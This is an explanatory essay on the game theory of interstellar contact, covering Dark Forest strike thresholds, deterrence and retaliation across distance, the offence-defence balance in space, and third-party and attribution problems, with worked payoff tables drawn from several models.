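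Two players who cannot communicate could still reasonably keep the peace in the first assurance game in the valley, so the lack of a common language does not create this trap by itself. Attack is the safer choice only with payoffs like those of the later version, where a surprise attack was ruinous for the victim. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) gives another reason the two sides might avoid the trap, based on other civilizations that neither has observed.

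Translation alone would not be enough to establish trust. A hostile civilization could send the same friendly words as a peaceful one, so Ou assumes that the receiver can learn nothing about intentions from messages. It might learn more from actions. Suppose that being trusted adds 5 to any civilization's payoff, and that sending some signal subtracts 3 from a peaceful sender's payoff and 8 from a hostile sender's. Only peaceful civilizations would send the signal, so the receiver could believe it without sharing a language with the sender. Ou suggests irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources and the disclosure of technology as possible signals, but leaves open whether any of them would work between stars. A civilization that disarmed would also have to survive until evidence of its disarmament reached the other.

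### Expecting the other side to choose alike

Ilan Fischer and Shacked Avrashi, psychologists at the University of Haifa, are more hopeful in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. They believe that humans would do best if extraterrestrials expected to make the same choices as humans. In *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens*, Smith quotes Fischer as saying that the extraterrestrials would not need to be friendly for this, because cooperation would give them "higher expected payoffs".

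Let s be the probability that the other side makes the same choice as oneself. Cooperation is then worth sR + (1 − s)S, and confrontation is worth sP + (1 − s)T. A player should cooperate if

s > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

Fischer and Avrashi let the probability of a strike by the other side depend on one's own choice. They use s for the probability that both sides make the same choice. If s is 0.9, the other side holds with probability 0.9 if the first side holds, but only 0.1 if the first side strikes. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, holding has the higher expected payoff when s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This contradicts the usual analysis, in which striking is better whatever the other side does.

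That is reasonable if the two sides think so much alike that North can predict South's choice from its own. But if South decides independently, North's choice cannot change South's, and North still gains 1 or 2 by striking. In earlier experiments, the theory predicted human choices well in games like this one, but those results are little evidence of whether an unknown species would choose the same way.

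Fischer and Avrashi tested the rule on 100,000 games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 100. In every game, they varied each side's estimate of s in eleven steps from 0 to 1. Humans did best on average when their own estimate was 0.5 and the extraterrestrials' was 1. In 73 per cent of the games, no other pair of estimates gave humans a better result.

A player who sets s at 0.5 treats the other side as equally likely to hold or strike, whatever the player does, which is the assumption used to test for risk dominance. Humans who followed the advice would therefore attack in the same symmetric assurance games as the fearful players described by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis. They would also attack in the prisoner's dilemma, while the extraterrestrials would hold because they were certain that humans would make the same choice they did, so humans would get 5 and the extraterrestrials 0.

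The best combination for humans thus includes cases in which they exploit a trusting partner. If both sides followed the same advice, each would try to appear similar while assuming only an even chance that the other was similar. Fischer and Avrashi recognize part of this problem and warn that a message of similarity from space might be a ploy.

They recommend that messages to extraterrestrials contain only simple images that suggest similarity, and leave out human goals, biology and culture, which might reveal differences. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's argument counts against this proposal too, because without a shared context a receiver might not understand that the images are about similarity. Fischer told Smith that later exchanges should raise the stakes slowly, through small steps that build trust. Between stars 50 light-years apart, ten such steps would take a thousand years.

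The random payoffs are another limitation. They all fall between 0 and 100, so extinction counts for no more than any other bad result. Fischer and Avrashi acknowledge the danger and suggest more cautious rules, such as maximin. But as noted earlier, maximin always leads to an attack in an assurance game.

### How likely must hostility be?

Another approach is to ask how sure a civilization must be that the other is hostile before it strikes. Tan's two-player Bayesian model (2026) takes this approach. Bayesian players assign probabilities to what they do not know and revise them as evidence comes in. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, groups Tan's model with those that assume a known set of players.

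The simplest threshold takes one line to derive. Let h be the probability that the other side is hostile and will attack if left alone. A strike costs C, and it avoids damage of D if the other side is hostile. Striking is better on average if hD is greater than C, so a civilization should strike when

h > C/D.

Suppose destruction counts as a loss of 1,000 and a hostile neighbour's attack would succeed with probability 0.7, so that striking first avoids an expected loss of 700. If a strike always works but involves a loss of 30, a civilization should strike when it thinks the probability of hostility is above 30/700, or about 4.3 per cent. If destruction counts as a loss of a million, this threshold falls to about 0.004 per cent. The survival premise therefore seems to justify an attack on the slightest suspicion.

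The calculation assumes that the strike cannot fail. A failed strike may turn a peaceful neighbour into an enemy, and *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) bases its case for deterrence between stars on the possibility of such retaliation. Ou includes this danger in a game between two civilizations that have located each other. Any strike succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the target strikes back with the same probability of success. With q at 0.7 and the other numbers unchanged, one civilization's payoffs are as follows.

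| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −700 |
| It strikes first | −240 | −240 |

The −240 combines the cost of 30 with the loss of 1,000 multiplied by the probability that the first strike fails and the reply succeeds, 0.3 × 0.7. A civilization should strike if the probability of an attack is above 240/700, or about 34 per cent. Writing K for the cost of a strike and M for the loss from destruction, Ou's general threshold is

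1 − q + K/(qM).

The last part, K/(qM), is the simple threshold from before, and the possibility of failure adds 1 − q to it.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | Simple threshold, loss of 1,000 | Ou's threshold, loss of 1,000 | Simple threshold, loss of 1,000,000 | Ou's threshold, loss of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 56.0% | 0.006% | 50.0% |
| 0.7 | 4.3% | 34.3% | 0.004% | 30.0% |
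| 0.9 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 0.003% | 10.0% |

Making destruction a thousand times worse hardly changes Ou's threshold, because a civilization risks destruction whether it waits or launches a strike that could fail. Even a civilization that cares only about survival has good reason not to attack a neighbour that is probably peaceful, unless its weapons are almost certain to work.

### When both sides strike

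The threshold applies to the probability that the other side will attack for any reason, including fear. Ou therefore supposes that a share π of civilizations will strike regardless of what they expect the other side to do, while the rest strike only if the probability of being attacked exceeds the threshold. If π is above the threshold, everyone strikes. If π is below it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and so is mutual striking as long as K is less than q²M.

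In the novel, the chain of suspicion always ends in an attack. Ou shows that the outcome depends on how the civilizations' thresholds are distributed, as the spread of fear does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A civilization's threshold is the probability of being attacked at which it would strike first. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a few civilizations that are certain to attack are enough to make everyone strike. If every threshold is 34 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of attack is too low to make any of them strike, and the chain stops immediately.

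When both equilibria are possible, small doubts about the payoffs lead players to choose the risk-dominant one, as in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model. For a very large M, striking is risk-dominant when the success rate of strikes, q, is greater than (1 − π)/2, where π is the share of civilizations that always attack. If that share is a tenth, strikes must succeed more than 45 per cent of the time. The Dark Forest argument is therefore sound in this model only if the success rate is above this threshold.

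Ou includes the risk of a technological explosion in π, the probability that a neighbour is hostile now or will become a deadly threat before anyone can check. If p is the probability that the neighbour is hostile now, and γ is the probability that a harmless neighbour becomes such a threat, then π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ). When p is 5 per cent and γ is 30 per cent, π is 33.5 per cent, just below the threshold of 34.3 per cent, and peace is possible. If γ rises to 35 per cent, π rises to about 38 per cent, and striking is the only equilibrium.

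Ou acknowledges assuming that any neighbour able to destroy a civilization is willing to do so. Much of the case for striking a weak neighbour depends on this assumption, which is hard to defend. In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, a civilization reluctant to attack could safely let its neighbour overtake it if it knew the neighbour was also reluctant.

Hiding requires much weaker assumptions. In Ou's model, hiding is better than broadcasting when the added risk of destruction, multiplied by M, is greater than the benefit of contact plus the cost of hiding. Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of detection by one percentage point, a tenth of civilizations attack those they detect, and 70 per cent of attacks succeed. The expected loss from broadcasting is then 0.0007 × M, which is 0.7 if M is 1,000 and 700 if M is a million. If M is large enough, hiding is better even when most civilizations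 are peaceful.

*The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, a blog post, distinguishes fearing a "Space Hitler" from thinking it rational to become one. A few violent civilizations are enough to justify the fear, but they do not make it rational for everyone else to attack.

Some people see evidence for the argument in the Fermi paradox, which Andrews, in *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, describes as the puzzle of why humans haven't met anyone in such an old universe. The lack of contact is weak evidence, because civilizations may be rare or short-lived rather than hiding, and even if they are hiding, that would not show that any of them attack.

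Ou used Lean, a computer program that checks proofs, to confirm that the results follow from the assumptions. Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe any real civilization.

### Several possible attackers

*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026, in the journal *Games*) turns episodes from Liu's three novels into formal games about survival, deterrence and first contact. In some of these games, as Dam describes them, an outside civilization immediately destroys anyone who gives away their position. This assumption makes hiding the best choice.

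The volunteer's dilemma has also been applied to first contact. In this game, everyone benefits if one player accepts a loss to do a job, but each would rather leave it to someone else. Suppose several civilizations have located the same dangerous neighbour, and one strike is enough to remove it. In an invented example, the attacker loses 1 by striking, perhaps because the strike reveals where it lives, and everyone loses 10 if nobody strikes.

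If all the possible attackers choose at random in the same way, each is indifferent between striking and not striking when the chance that nobody else will strike is one in ten. With two possible attackers, each strikes with probability 0.9, and the target escapes 1 per cent of the time. With ten, each strikes with probability about 0.23, and the target escapes about 8 per cent of the time. Adding possible attackers therefore makes each one less likely to strike and the target slightly safer. There are also equilibria in which one civilization always strikes, but hidden civilizations would have no way to agree on which.

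### Where the models disagree

| Model | Choices | Can a civilization hide? | Result | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vladar | Listen or broadcast | Yes, by only listening | Broadcast to a few stars | Exploitation has a moderate, finite cost |
| Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis | Attack or hold back | Only before contact | Fear may lead both to attack | Messages mean nothing, and attack is the safer choice |
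| Fischer and Avrashi | Cooperate or confront | No | Cooperate if the other side is likely enough to choose alike | One's own choice is a guide to the other's |
| Navarro and Pereau | Several games, one with a choice of whether to volunteer for a strike | Yes, in the games where exposure is fatal | Hide, and leave the strike to others | Outsiders destroy whoever is exposed, and a strike has a cost |
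| Ou | Hide or broadcast, then wait or strike | Yes, until detected | Hide, and strike if strikes usually succeed | Survival matters far more than contact |

De Vladar and Ou disagree about broadcasting mainly because they assign different losses to being destroyed. If the loss from exploitation were a hundred times de Vladar's figure, his rule would call for at most one broadcast instead of 10 to 100, and a civilization that put survival above everything else would send none.

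Under the payoffs in Ou's game, whether a civilization should attack depends heavily on how often strikes succeed. At even odds, it should strike if strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, as in the trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis describe. If they succeed only 40 per cent of the time, it should wait, even though it still cannot understand its neighbour's messages. Fischer and Avrashi's rule would favour waiting even at the 70 per cent success rate, as long as the two sides were more than about 66 per cent likely to make the same choice.

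Hiding still matters after one civilization detects another, because the other may not have detected it. The two-player games of attack assume that both sides know of each other, so a player that does not strike must wait to see whether the other will. A civilization that has not been detected can instead stay quiet, and its neighbour cannot strike it out of fear without knowing it exists.

Ou simulated a hundred civilizations with one-sided detection. New civilizations copied the behaviour of survivors, a tenth of all civilizations attacked whatever they found, and 70 per cent of strikes succeeded. In all twelve runs, the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less. Civilizations outside the tenth that always attacked also almost stopped striking, although striking would have been the risk-dominant choice between two that had found each other. Most strikes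 killed civilizations that posed no immediate threat, while failed attacks and exposure endangered the attackers.

In a second simulation, civilizations grew at different rates and decided for themselves whether to strike. Non-hostile civilizations attacked 68 per cent of those they found that were at most a fifth of their size, but only 1 per cent of those about their own size. Almost all these attacks stopped when Ou made each strike use a hundred times as many resources. The settings were invented, so the results are not evidence about real civilizations, but they show that unequal growth can bring back the motive to strike among civilizations that leave others of similar size alone.

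## Retaliation, distance and the advantage of defence

In Ou's game, a civilization that strikes first risks destruction only if its strike fails. A target can add to that risk by keeping weapons that would survive even a devastating attack, so that it could still retaliate. Strategists call this second-strike capability.

Keeping a few weapons safe is much easier than destroying all of them. Suppose South hides 20 guns around the valley, and North's surprise attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, North would need about a 99.7 per cent chance against each gun. If a single gun can wreck North's town, South needs only one surviving gun to retaliate. This calculation assumes that the guns don't share a weakness. If all 20 depend on one command post,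 North can disable them all by destroying it.

According to Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens?*, a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Eisenhower in 1954 on a plan to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. Talk of preventive war faded as the arsenals grew and missile submarines made it nearly impossible to destroy either side's ability to retaliate. Submarines are also good weapons for a surprise attack. *Colder Wars*, an essay on a personal website, points out that missiles fired from waters near a capital could complete an attack within half an hour. Submarines support deterrence only as long as neither side can find the other's.

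Korhonen also suggests that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 per cent of a civilization may deter it from attacking. He bases this range on an analysis in which the ability to hit any ten cities was enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's population. The range reflects what nuclear planners have assumed, and aliens might tolerate far more or far less.

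### Korhonen's four probabilities

Korhonen considers an attacker that wants to destroy another civilization because it fears what that civilization may do later. To escape punishment, it must identify every essential target, hit them all with enough force, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no other civilization able and willing to attack it in response. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four conditions and subtracts the result from 1:

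P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no other attacker).

He works out the cases of 90 and 95 per cent confidence. The other rows below use the same formula.

| Attacker's confidence in each condition | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|
| 80% | 59% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 18.5% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the four conditions are independent, so that failing at one doesn't change the chance of failing at another. An attacker with 95 per cent confidence in each condition would face a 5 per cent chance of punishment if the failures always occurred together, and a 20 per cent chance if they never did. Korhonen's 18.5 per cent is near the top of that range. At 90 per cent confidence, the range is 10 to 40 per cent.

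Some overlap is likely, because an attacker with a poor map will miss targets and leave weapons intact. Assuming independence therefore probably exaggerates the danger to the attacker, although a heavier bombardment might destroy more weapons but also attract more attention.

In the formula, every imperfect attack also leads to retaliation. Korhonen acknowledges that survivors might be unable to retaliate, or might keep quiet to avoid a second attack. If only half of the imperfect attacks led to retaliation, the 18.5 per cent would fall to about 9 per cent.

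Korhonen leaves readers to judge whether 90 or 95 per cent confidence is realistic. His best argument for doubting it is that an attacker could learn to judge alien defences accurately only by fighting aliens, and few civilizations are likely to have fought and survived many such wars. Still, using the same confidence level for every condition is arbitrary. Finding the targets would be easy if everyone lived on one planet, but much harder if they lived in thousands of cold, dark habitats. If the attacker has only a 50 per cent chance of finding everything, perfect weapons cannot raise its overall chance of success above 50 per cent.

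Korhonen thinks that a risk of punishment of nearly 20 per cent would at least make an attacker cautious. But a frightened attacker would compare that risk with the danger of waiting. If it believes the other civilization has a 30 per cent chance of destroying it later, attacking is safer, even with an 18.5 per cent chance of equally ruinous punishment.

The model applies best to the attackers that Korhonen considers most dangerous, civilizations confined to one star system. Having so few places to live gives them the most reason to fear others, but also the most to lose from retaliation. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half that of the world's nuclear weapons.

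### What delay does to each side

Korhonen first calculates the delay for a million civilizations spread evenly through the galaxy, a number he calls highly optimistic. Neighbours would then be about 200 light-years apart on average. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. With 100,000 civilizations, the average distance would be about 430 light-years and the total delay almost 900 years.

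The target's warning time depends on how far the weapon lags behind the light from its launch. The figures below assume a distance of 200 light-years.

| Speed of the weapon | Age of the attacker's information at impact | Longest possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 2,200 years | 1,800 years |
| 50% | 600 years | 200 years |
| 90% | 422 years | 22 years |
| 99% | 402 years | 2 years |
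| Light beam | 400 years | None |

A faster weapon can eliminate the warning, but the information used to launch it will always be at least 400 years old at impact. An attack that reached Earth in the 2020s would have been planned for the Earth of the 1620s at the latest. If the target's economy grew by 1 per cent a year in the meantime, it would be more than 50 times as large. A projectile with sensors and engines can correct its aim as it approaches, but it cannot increase the size of the attack.

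The target might get much less warning than the table allows, because it might not notice the launch. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a simple probe moving at 12 per cent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

The delay also gives a frightened civilization a reason to attack early. If it waits for clear evidence of a threat, its weapons will arrive at least four centuries after the events it saw. A very old civilization could avoid this problem by stationing automated weapons near other stars. Korhonen replies that such weapons should have struck before humans developed technology, so Earth's survival is evidence against hostile civilizations of that kind nearby.

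Survivors would also have time to recover. A population of 5,000 growing by 1 per cent a year would reach 7 billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen puts the time at little more than 700 years, but that would require growth of about 2 per cent. Either period is short for an attacker seeking permanent safety.

If an attack takes 200 years to land, retaliation cannot land for another 200 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a loss at that point counts for only 13 per cent as much as an equal gain when the attack lands. The threat of retaliation therefore deters patient civilizations most, and these may also gain most from eliminating a rival.

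In one respect, distance makes deterrence safer. Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, which creates a risk of accidental war. Korhonen points out that a civilization whose retaliation will take centuries to arrive doesn't need to launch so quickly.

### Knowing whom to punish

A target can retaliate only if it knows who attacked. After a nuclear explosion on Earth, investigators can trace the bomb's origin from the fallout. *Colder Wars* argues that an attacker in space could avoid being traced by using a comet or asteroid from the target's own outer solar system. The attacker could also steal one from a third system, so that the victim blamed the wrong party. A hidden fleet that launches when its home stops broadcasting would then have no reliable target.

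This is a serious objection to Korhonen's model, in which the attacker gains nothing by concealing its identity. The objection matters less if the victim knows of only one other civilization, although the victim may then retaliate against that civilization for someone else's attack. Hiding the source also has drawbacks, since an attacker must first send equipment to the outer solar system without anyone noticing.

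Torres argued in 2018 that distance would undermine deterrence in other ways. As *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) summarises the argument, human colonies would evolve into different species, communication would break down, new weapons would make retaliation unreliable, and no government could keep the peace over such distances. The blog post replies that isolated colonies with no shared resources would have less to fight about. This is a good reply to the fear of wars over resources, but a weaker one to the fear of a neighbour's future power, which may arise from the mere belief that the neighbour could attack.

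### The case for defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Defence has the advantage if an attacker must spend much more to destroy something than its owner must spend to protect it.

Conquest is especially difficult across interstellar distances because an invasion fleet has to slow down on arrival. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at 10 per cent of light speed, each tonne of ship needs 1.7 tonnes of fuel to stop from 10 per cent of light speed, and about 240 tonnes to stop from 50 per cent. The exhaust points toward the target, which makes the fleet easy to see. The invaders arrive with only what they brought, while the defenders have all their factories nearby.

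*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, claims that defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. It adds that defenders could destroy anything worth stealing, and that anyone who needed resources could find them at billions of undefended stars. The reply makes an exception for opponents with very unequal technology. It also acknowledges that no serious strategic studies of interstellar war exist, so its orders-of-magnitude estimate is a judgement.

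In the recorded talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg lists similar conditions that would stop war in space, including flat borders between civilizations with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies, in which defenders destroy what an invader wants. Flat borders presumably help because neither civilization can surround the other. Unlike Korhonen, Sandberg does not expect mutually assured destruction to work at large enough scales, so his case for peace depends on attacks failing or gaining the attacker nothing.

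Several of these advantages protect only against conquest. An attacker that wants to remove a future threat does not need to slow down, occupy anything or leave resources intact, so a defender cannot deter it by threatening to destroy its own resources.

Dispersal and movement also protect against destruction. A habitat in open space, unlike a planet, can dodge an attack by changing its velocity. A change of one metre per second, slower than walking pace, would put it about 12.6 million kilometres from its predicted position after 400 years. *Space settlement and the time of perils* observes that if there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive to produce a large future population. However, survival alone does not deter an attack, since some of the paper's hypothetical survivors live in Neolithic conditions and could not retaliate.

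### The case for attack

*Colder Wars* argues that attacks in space would combine the features that made a nuclear first strike tempting. They could come from any direction, each could be devastating, and the target could neither stop them nor see them coming in time. Its main example is a comet, asteroid or small moon accelerated to a large fraction of light speed. Blowing the object apart would not help much, because a billion tons of ice would still be heading for the target.

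Accelerating a billion tonnes to half the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the Sun emits in 36 seconds, which is more than humanity uses in 20 million years. But an attacker could use much smaller weapons against fragile habitats. At 99 per cent of light speed, one gram carries the energy of about 130,000 tons of TNT.

Defenders only need to make a large projectile miss, not destroy it. If they reach it a light-year from Earth while it is moving at half the speed of light, changing its sideways speed by about 10 centimetres per second is enough. If they first reach a slower probe 12 hours before impact, they need a change of about 150 metres per second. Early detection therefore makes defence much easier, unless the projectile can steer back on course.

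*Colder Wars* considers this reply too. A planet's defenders can build large lasers, dig shelters and use the oceans to absorb heat, but an attacker can also bury lasers in an asteroid. The asteroid can lose every exchange and still succeed if enough of it reaches the target. *Colder Wars* says it is unclear who would win, then assumes the attacker would. Its claim that first strikes are "nigh-guaranteed" depends on that assumption.

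Lasers would give no warning, but a beam spreads to a width roughly equal to its wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. Infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, sent from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, would spread to about 1,900 kilometres after 200 light-years, which is still narrower than Earth. By the time it reached the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, the beam would be about 24 million kilometres wide and extremely weak. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, gives this spreading as its main objection to claims about precise laser attacks between galaxies.

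Self-replicating weapons could make up for an invader's lack of factories. If their numbers doubled every year, one machine would become more than a trillion in 40 years, so an attacker might need to get only one through. That machine would still have to slow down, find unguarded material and avoid detection while it multiplied. The defender could replicate its own machines too, and would start with far more of them.

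Torres goes further and imagines weapons that could destroy a whole galaxy. According to the reply to Torres, pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would require converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy and would take tens of millions of years. That is a good reason to dismiss this weapon, but a planet is much easier to destroy than a galaxy.

The balance between attack and defence may therefore change with distance. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says Earth orbit is dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast. Farther out, a target has time to move. Better interstellar travel might make attacks easier again, and he considers the balance within a galaxy very unclear. At the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries civilizations out of one another's reach, which favours defence.

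### How the balance changes the incentive to strike

A small change to Ou's game shows how retaliation and defence affect the decision. As before, q is the chance that an attack destroys its target, K is the cost of attacking, and M is the loss from destruction. Let u be the chance that the target can still retaliate, and i the chance that it knows whom to hit. If retaliation succeeds as often as a first strike, a civilization should strike only when it thinks the probability of being attacked is above

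u × i + K/(qM).

In Ou's version, the target can reply only if the strike fails, so u is 1 − q. The target always knows who attacked. The table uses the earlier values of 30 for K and 1,000 for M.

| Chance that a first strike destroys its target | Chance that the target can still retaliate | Chance that it knows whom to hit | Probability of attack above which striking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
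| 90% | 10% | 100% | 13% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% | 85% |
| 90% | 82% | 25% | 24% |
| 30% | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | Never |
| 10% | 90% | 25% | 53% |

Hidden weapons raise the threshold from 13 to 85 per cent, even though they do not protect any homes. Strong defences have a similar effect, because a strike that usually fails removes little of the danger. Anonymity weakens both effects, but less so when defence is very strong, because the attacker still has to spend resources on a strike that will probably fail.

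Building these protections can create a reason to attack. A civilization that is vulnerable today but will soon have hidden weapons or distant colonies is like the rising side in Fearon's model, because a neighbour that fears it will never have a better chance to strike. Korhonen compares humanity's position to the Soviet Union's as it appeared to the United States between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet nuclear test. He estimates that, if technology keeps advancing at its present rate, an attacker would have to strike this century to avoid facing a civilization well established in space. An attacker that had discovered humanity through stray radio signals would need forces already prepared within about 100 light-years.

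## Third parties and agents not yet detected

One of the four conditions in Korhonen's formula was that no other civilization would attack the attacker. A third party can change a two-player game even if it never attacks, because the players take it into account. Suppose a third settlement, West, can reach both North and South, which face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| What West does | T | R | P | S | Game between North and South |
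|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Makes a lone striker lose 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |
| Seizes land from both after a war | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Chicken |

If West punishes lone strikers, attacking a peaceful neighbour leaves the attacker worse off than peace would, and North should strike only if it thinks an attack by South is more likely than not. West must punish more than two-thirds of such strikes to change the game in this way. If West instead waits for a war and then robs both sides, mutual attack becomes the worst result, and fear of attack becomes a reason not to strike.

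A weak third party can benefit most from a fight between stronger ones. In a truel, a duel among three players, suppose North, South and West fire in turn until one is left, and hit 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the time. North and South are each other's most dangerous opponents, so they fire at each other, and West does best to hold its fire until one of them is dead. West then survives about 53 per cent of the time, more often than North or South. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* shows that some truels in which the two stronger players fire first also have an equilibrium that gives the strongest player the best chance of surviving.

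### Several possible victims

The same attacker may also threaten a third party. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) describes two governments that can each strike a terrorist group threatening both. Each strike gives both governments 4 and takes 6 from the one that carries it out. If both strike, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 2 and the other gains 4, so neither strikes. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the preemptive strike is the cooperative move. *Counterterrorism*, an article in *The Journal of Conflict Resolution*, concludes that governments usually strike shared enemies too little and often spend too much guarding themselves.

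Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, adds that the number of raids depends on the order in which the threatened players decide whether to neutralize a raider in advance. The players decide separately and differ in how attractive they are to raiders. Raids are fewest when the least attractive target decides first and the most attractive last.

In an invented example, three bands of raiders threaten a valley where North is the richest settlement and West is the poorest. Each band will raid the richest settlement that no other band has raided. Before the raids, each settlement can destroy one band, and would lose less by doing so than by being raided.

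If West decides first, it destroys one of the three bands. South destroys another, because it can count on North to destroy the last one, which would otherwise raid North. North does so, and nobody is raided. If North decides first, it does nothing, because it is safe only if all three bands are gone, and West will not destroy one if somebody else already has. South does nothing either. West then destroys one band to protect itself, and the other two raid North and South.

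With a fourth band, nobody strikes in either order, because no settlement can make itself safe. Three strikes would still have reduced the number of raids from three to one. Dam quotes the same result from Konrad's model, in which defenders neutralize no attackers when the attackers outnumber them. Konrad's attackers do not retaliate against those who strike them, and his players know exactly who the attackers are. Retaliation would give each player another reason to leave the strike to somebody else.

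*Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025) finds that a three-player contest is less intense when the two players on the same side arm as an alliance than when they arm separately. All three players do better, including the one facing the alliance.

### The bystander who may be next

An attacker that could not defeat two victims together may still defeat them one at a time. In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) attribute this to the bystander's uncertainty about what the attacker wants. Suppose West attacks North while South looks on. A settlement loses 1 if West conquers it, and loses 0.4 by fighting, whether or not it is conquered. West wins with probability 0.8 against one victim and 0.2 against two. A victim therefore expects to lose 1 by surrendering, 1.2 by fighting alone and 0.6 by fighting with help.

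If South knew it was West's next target after North, it would join North, and North would fight because it could count on South's help. But West may want only North. South expects to lose 0.6 by joining, so it joins only if it thinks the chance of being next is above 60 per cent. If South stays out, North surrenders.

South must infer its chance of being attacked next from the attack on North. In one version, the two settlements are worth two random amounts between 0 and 1 to West, and everyone knows that North is worth more. If West expects North to surrender, it attacks whenever North is worth more than c, the cost of an attack. South's chance of being next is then (1 − c)/(1 + c).

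| Cost of an attack | South's chance of being next | South's response | Chance that West attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.25 | Just above 60% | Joins North | 0% |
| Just above 0.25 | Just below 60% | Stays out | About 94% |

A small increase in the losses from attacking can thus make an attack much more likely. An attacker willing to accept large losses is more likely to have a special reason for wanting North, so South has less reason to think it is next. In about 56 per cent of cases just above the threshold, West goes on to attack South as well. The losses may be moral or diplomatic, so an attack that everyone considered unthinkable may alarm bystanders less than a routine one.

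The jump depends on which equilibrium the victims play. Even when an attack costs more than 0.25, there is another equilibrium in which South would join and West never attacks. Che and colleagues get the jump by assuming that the victims play the equilibrium the attacker prefers, or one in which they resist only some of the time.

Bystanders are more likely to stay out when the attacker has a known claim on the first victim, and more likely to join the fight when an attacker interested in one victim is usually interested in the others too. In 1938 Hitler presented the Sudetenland as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans. Mátyás Rákosi removed his opponents in Hungary one group at a time, a method he called "salami tactics", and each group could hope that it was not next. Che and colleagues use these cases as illustrations. The cases fit the model, but the model is not tested against cases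 in which bystanders did join.

The same uncertainty affects a settlement that strikes out of real fear. It will say its target was uniquely dangerous, but a conqueror would say the same. If bystanders accept this claim from both, they leave conquerors unpunished, and if they accept it from neither, they may unite against a settlement that struck in defense.

### When nobody knows who attacked

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that a target's chance of knowing whom to punish, which the previous section treated as fixed, depends partly on how other possible attackers behave. Suppose somebody burns South's barn and leaves no tracks. If North and West each burn barns in 10 per cent of seasons, South should suspect them equally. If West starts burning barns in 30 per cent of seasons, North's share of the suspicion falls from 50 to 25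 per cent. A cautious South may then stop retaliating against North, which gives North a reason to burn more barns. If North does so, South has less reason to suspect West.

Because each attacker can hide behind the others, a defender cannot deter them one at a time. Baliga and colleagues nevertheless find that their game has only one equilibrium, so this feedback does not leave the outcome open. They separate three mistakes a defender can make:

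- In a false alarm, it perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party had simulated one.
- In a detection failure, it misses a real attack. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was damaging their centrifuges at Natanz.
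- In a misidentification, it blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but some other improvements in identifying attackers can weaken it. Suppose South investigates 100 fires, of which North set 60, and retaliates whenever it is at least 50 per cent sure that North is guilty. It therefore retaliates after every fire. A new test then proves North's guilt in 30 cases. North set only 30 of the remaining 70 fires, or 43 per cent, so South does not retaliate for those, and North escapes punishment for half of the fires it set.

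Attackers also exploit these doubts. According to American authorities, a Russian military agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a standoff, a third party that wanted a war could attack one side and leave evidence pointing to the other. Defenders have a reason to mislead as well. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards et al., 2017) points out that states gain by overstating their ability to trace attacks.

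### Witnesses that nobody has seen

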